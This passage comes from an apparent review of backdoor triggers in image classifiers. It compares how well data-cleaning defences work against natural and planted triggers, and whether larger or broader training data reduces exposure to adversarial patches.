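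Across four networks, the average success rate fell from 71.5% to 40.8% for natural patches and, in a separate set of tests, from 93.3% to 1.9% for planted triggers. The difference makes sense if part of the benefit comes from discarding poisoned images, since a clean data set has none. If natural triggers come from features that many ordinary photographs share, removing a few unusual photographs won't help much.

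### Larger and more varied data

Tao and colleagues suggest that more diverse training data, perhaps from large unlabelled collections, could reduce natural triggers, but they did not test this. Pictures from other sources should weaken a trigger that exploits an accidental regularity, such as too much blue in the photographs of one class, but if the trigger consists of the target class's real features, more pictures will only reinforce the classifier's reliance on them.

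The available comparisons don't settle whether training on more data reduces exposure. Among Cools and colleagues' transformers, the one pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection was harder to fool than the one pretrained on standard ImageNet, but this is a single pair of models. In the tests by Pintor and colleagues, models trained on much more data had the highest accuracy on images with patches, but they also had the highest accuracy without them. The patches made these models predict the target class only slightly less often than ordinary models did. All ten patches came from other networks, so the test gives little evidence about triggers that an attacker could find on the larger models directly.

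Some transfer results on CIFAR-100 even link broader training to greater exposure. Ge and colleagues' trigger worked better on a model trained on more images, and Xu and colleagues' pattern worked best on transformers with broad pretraining.
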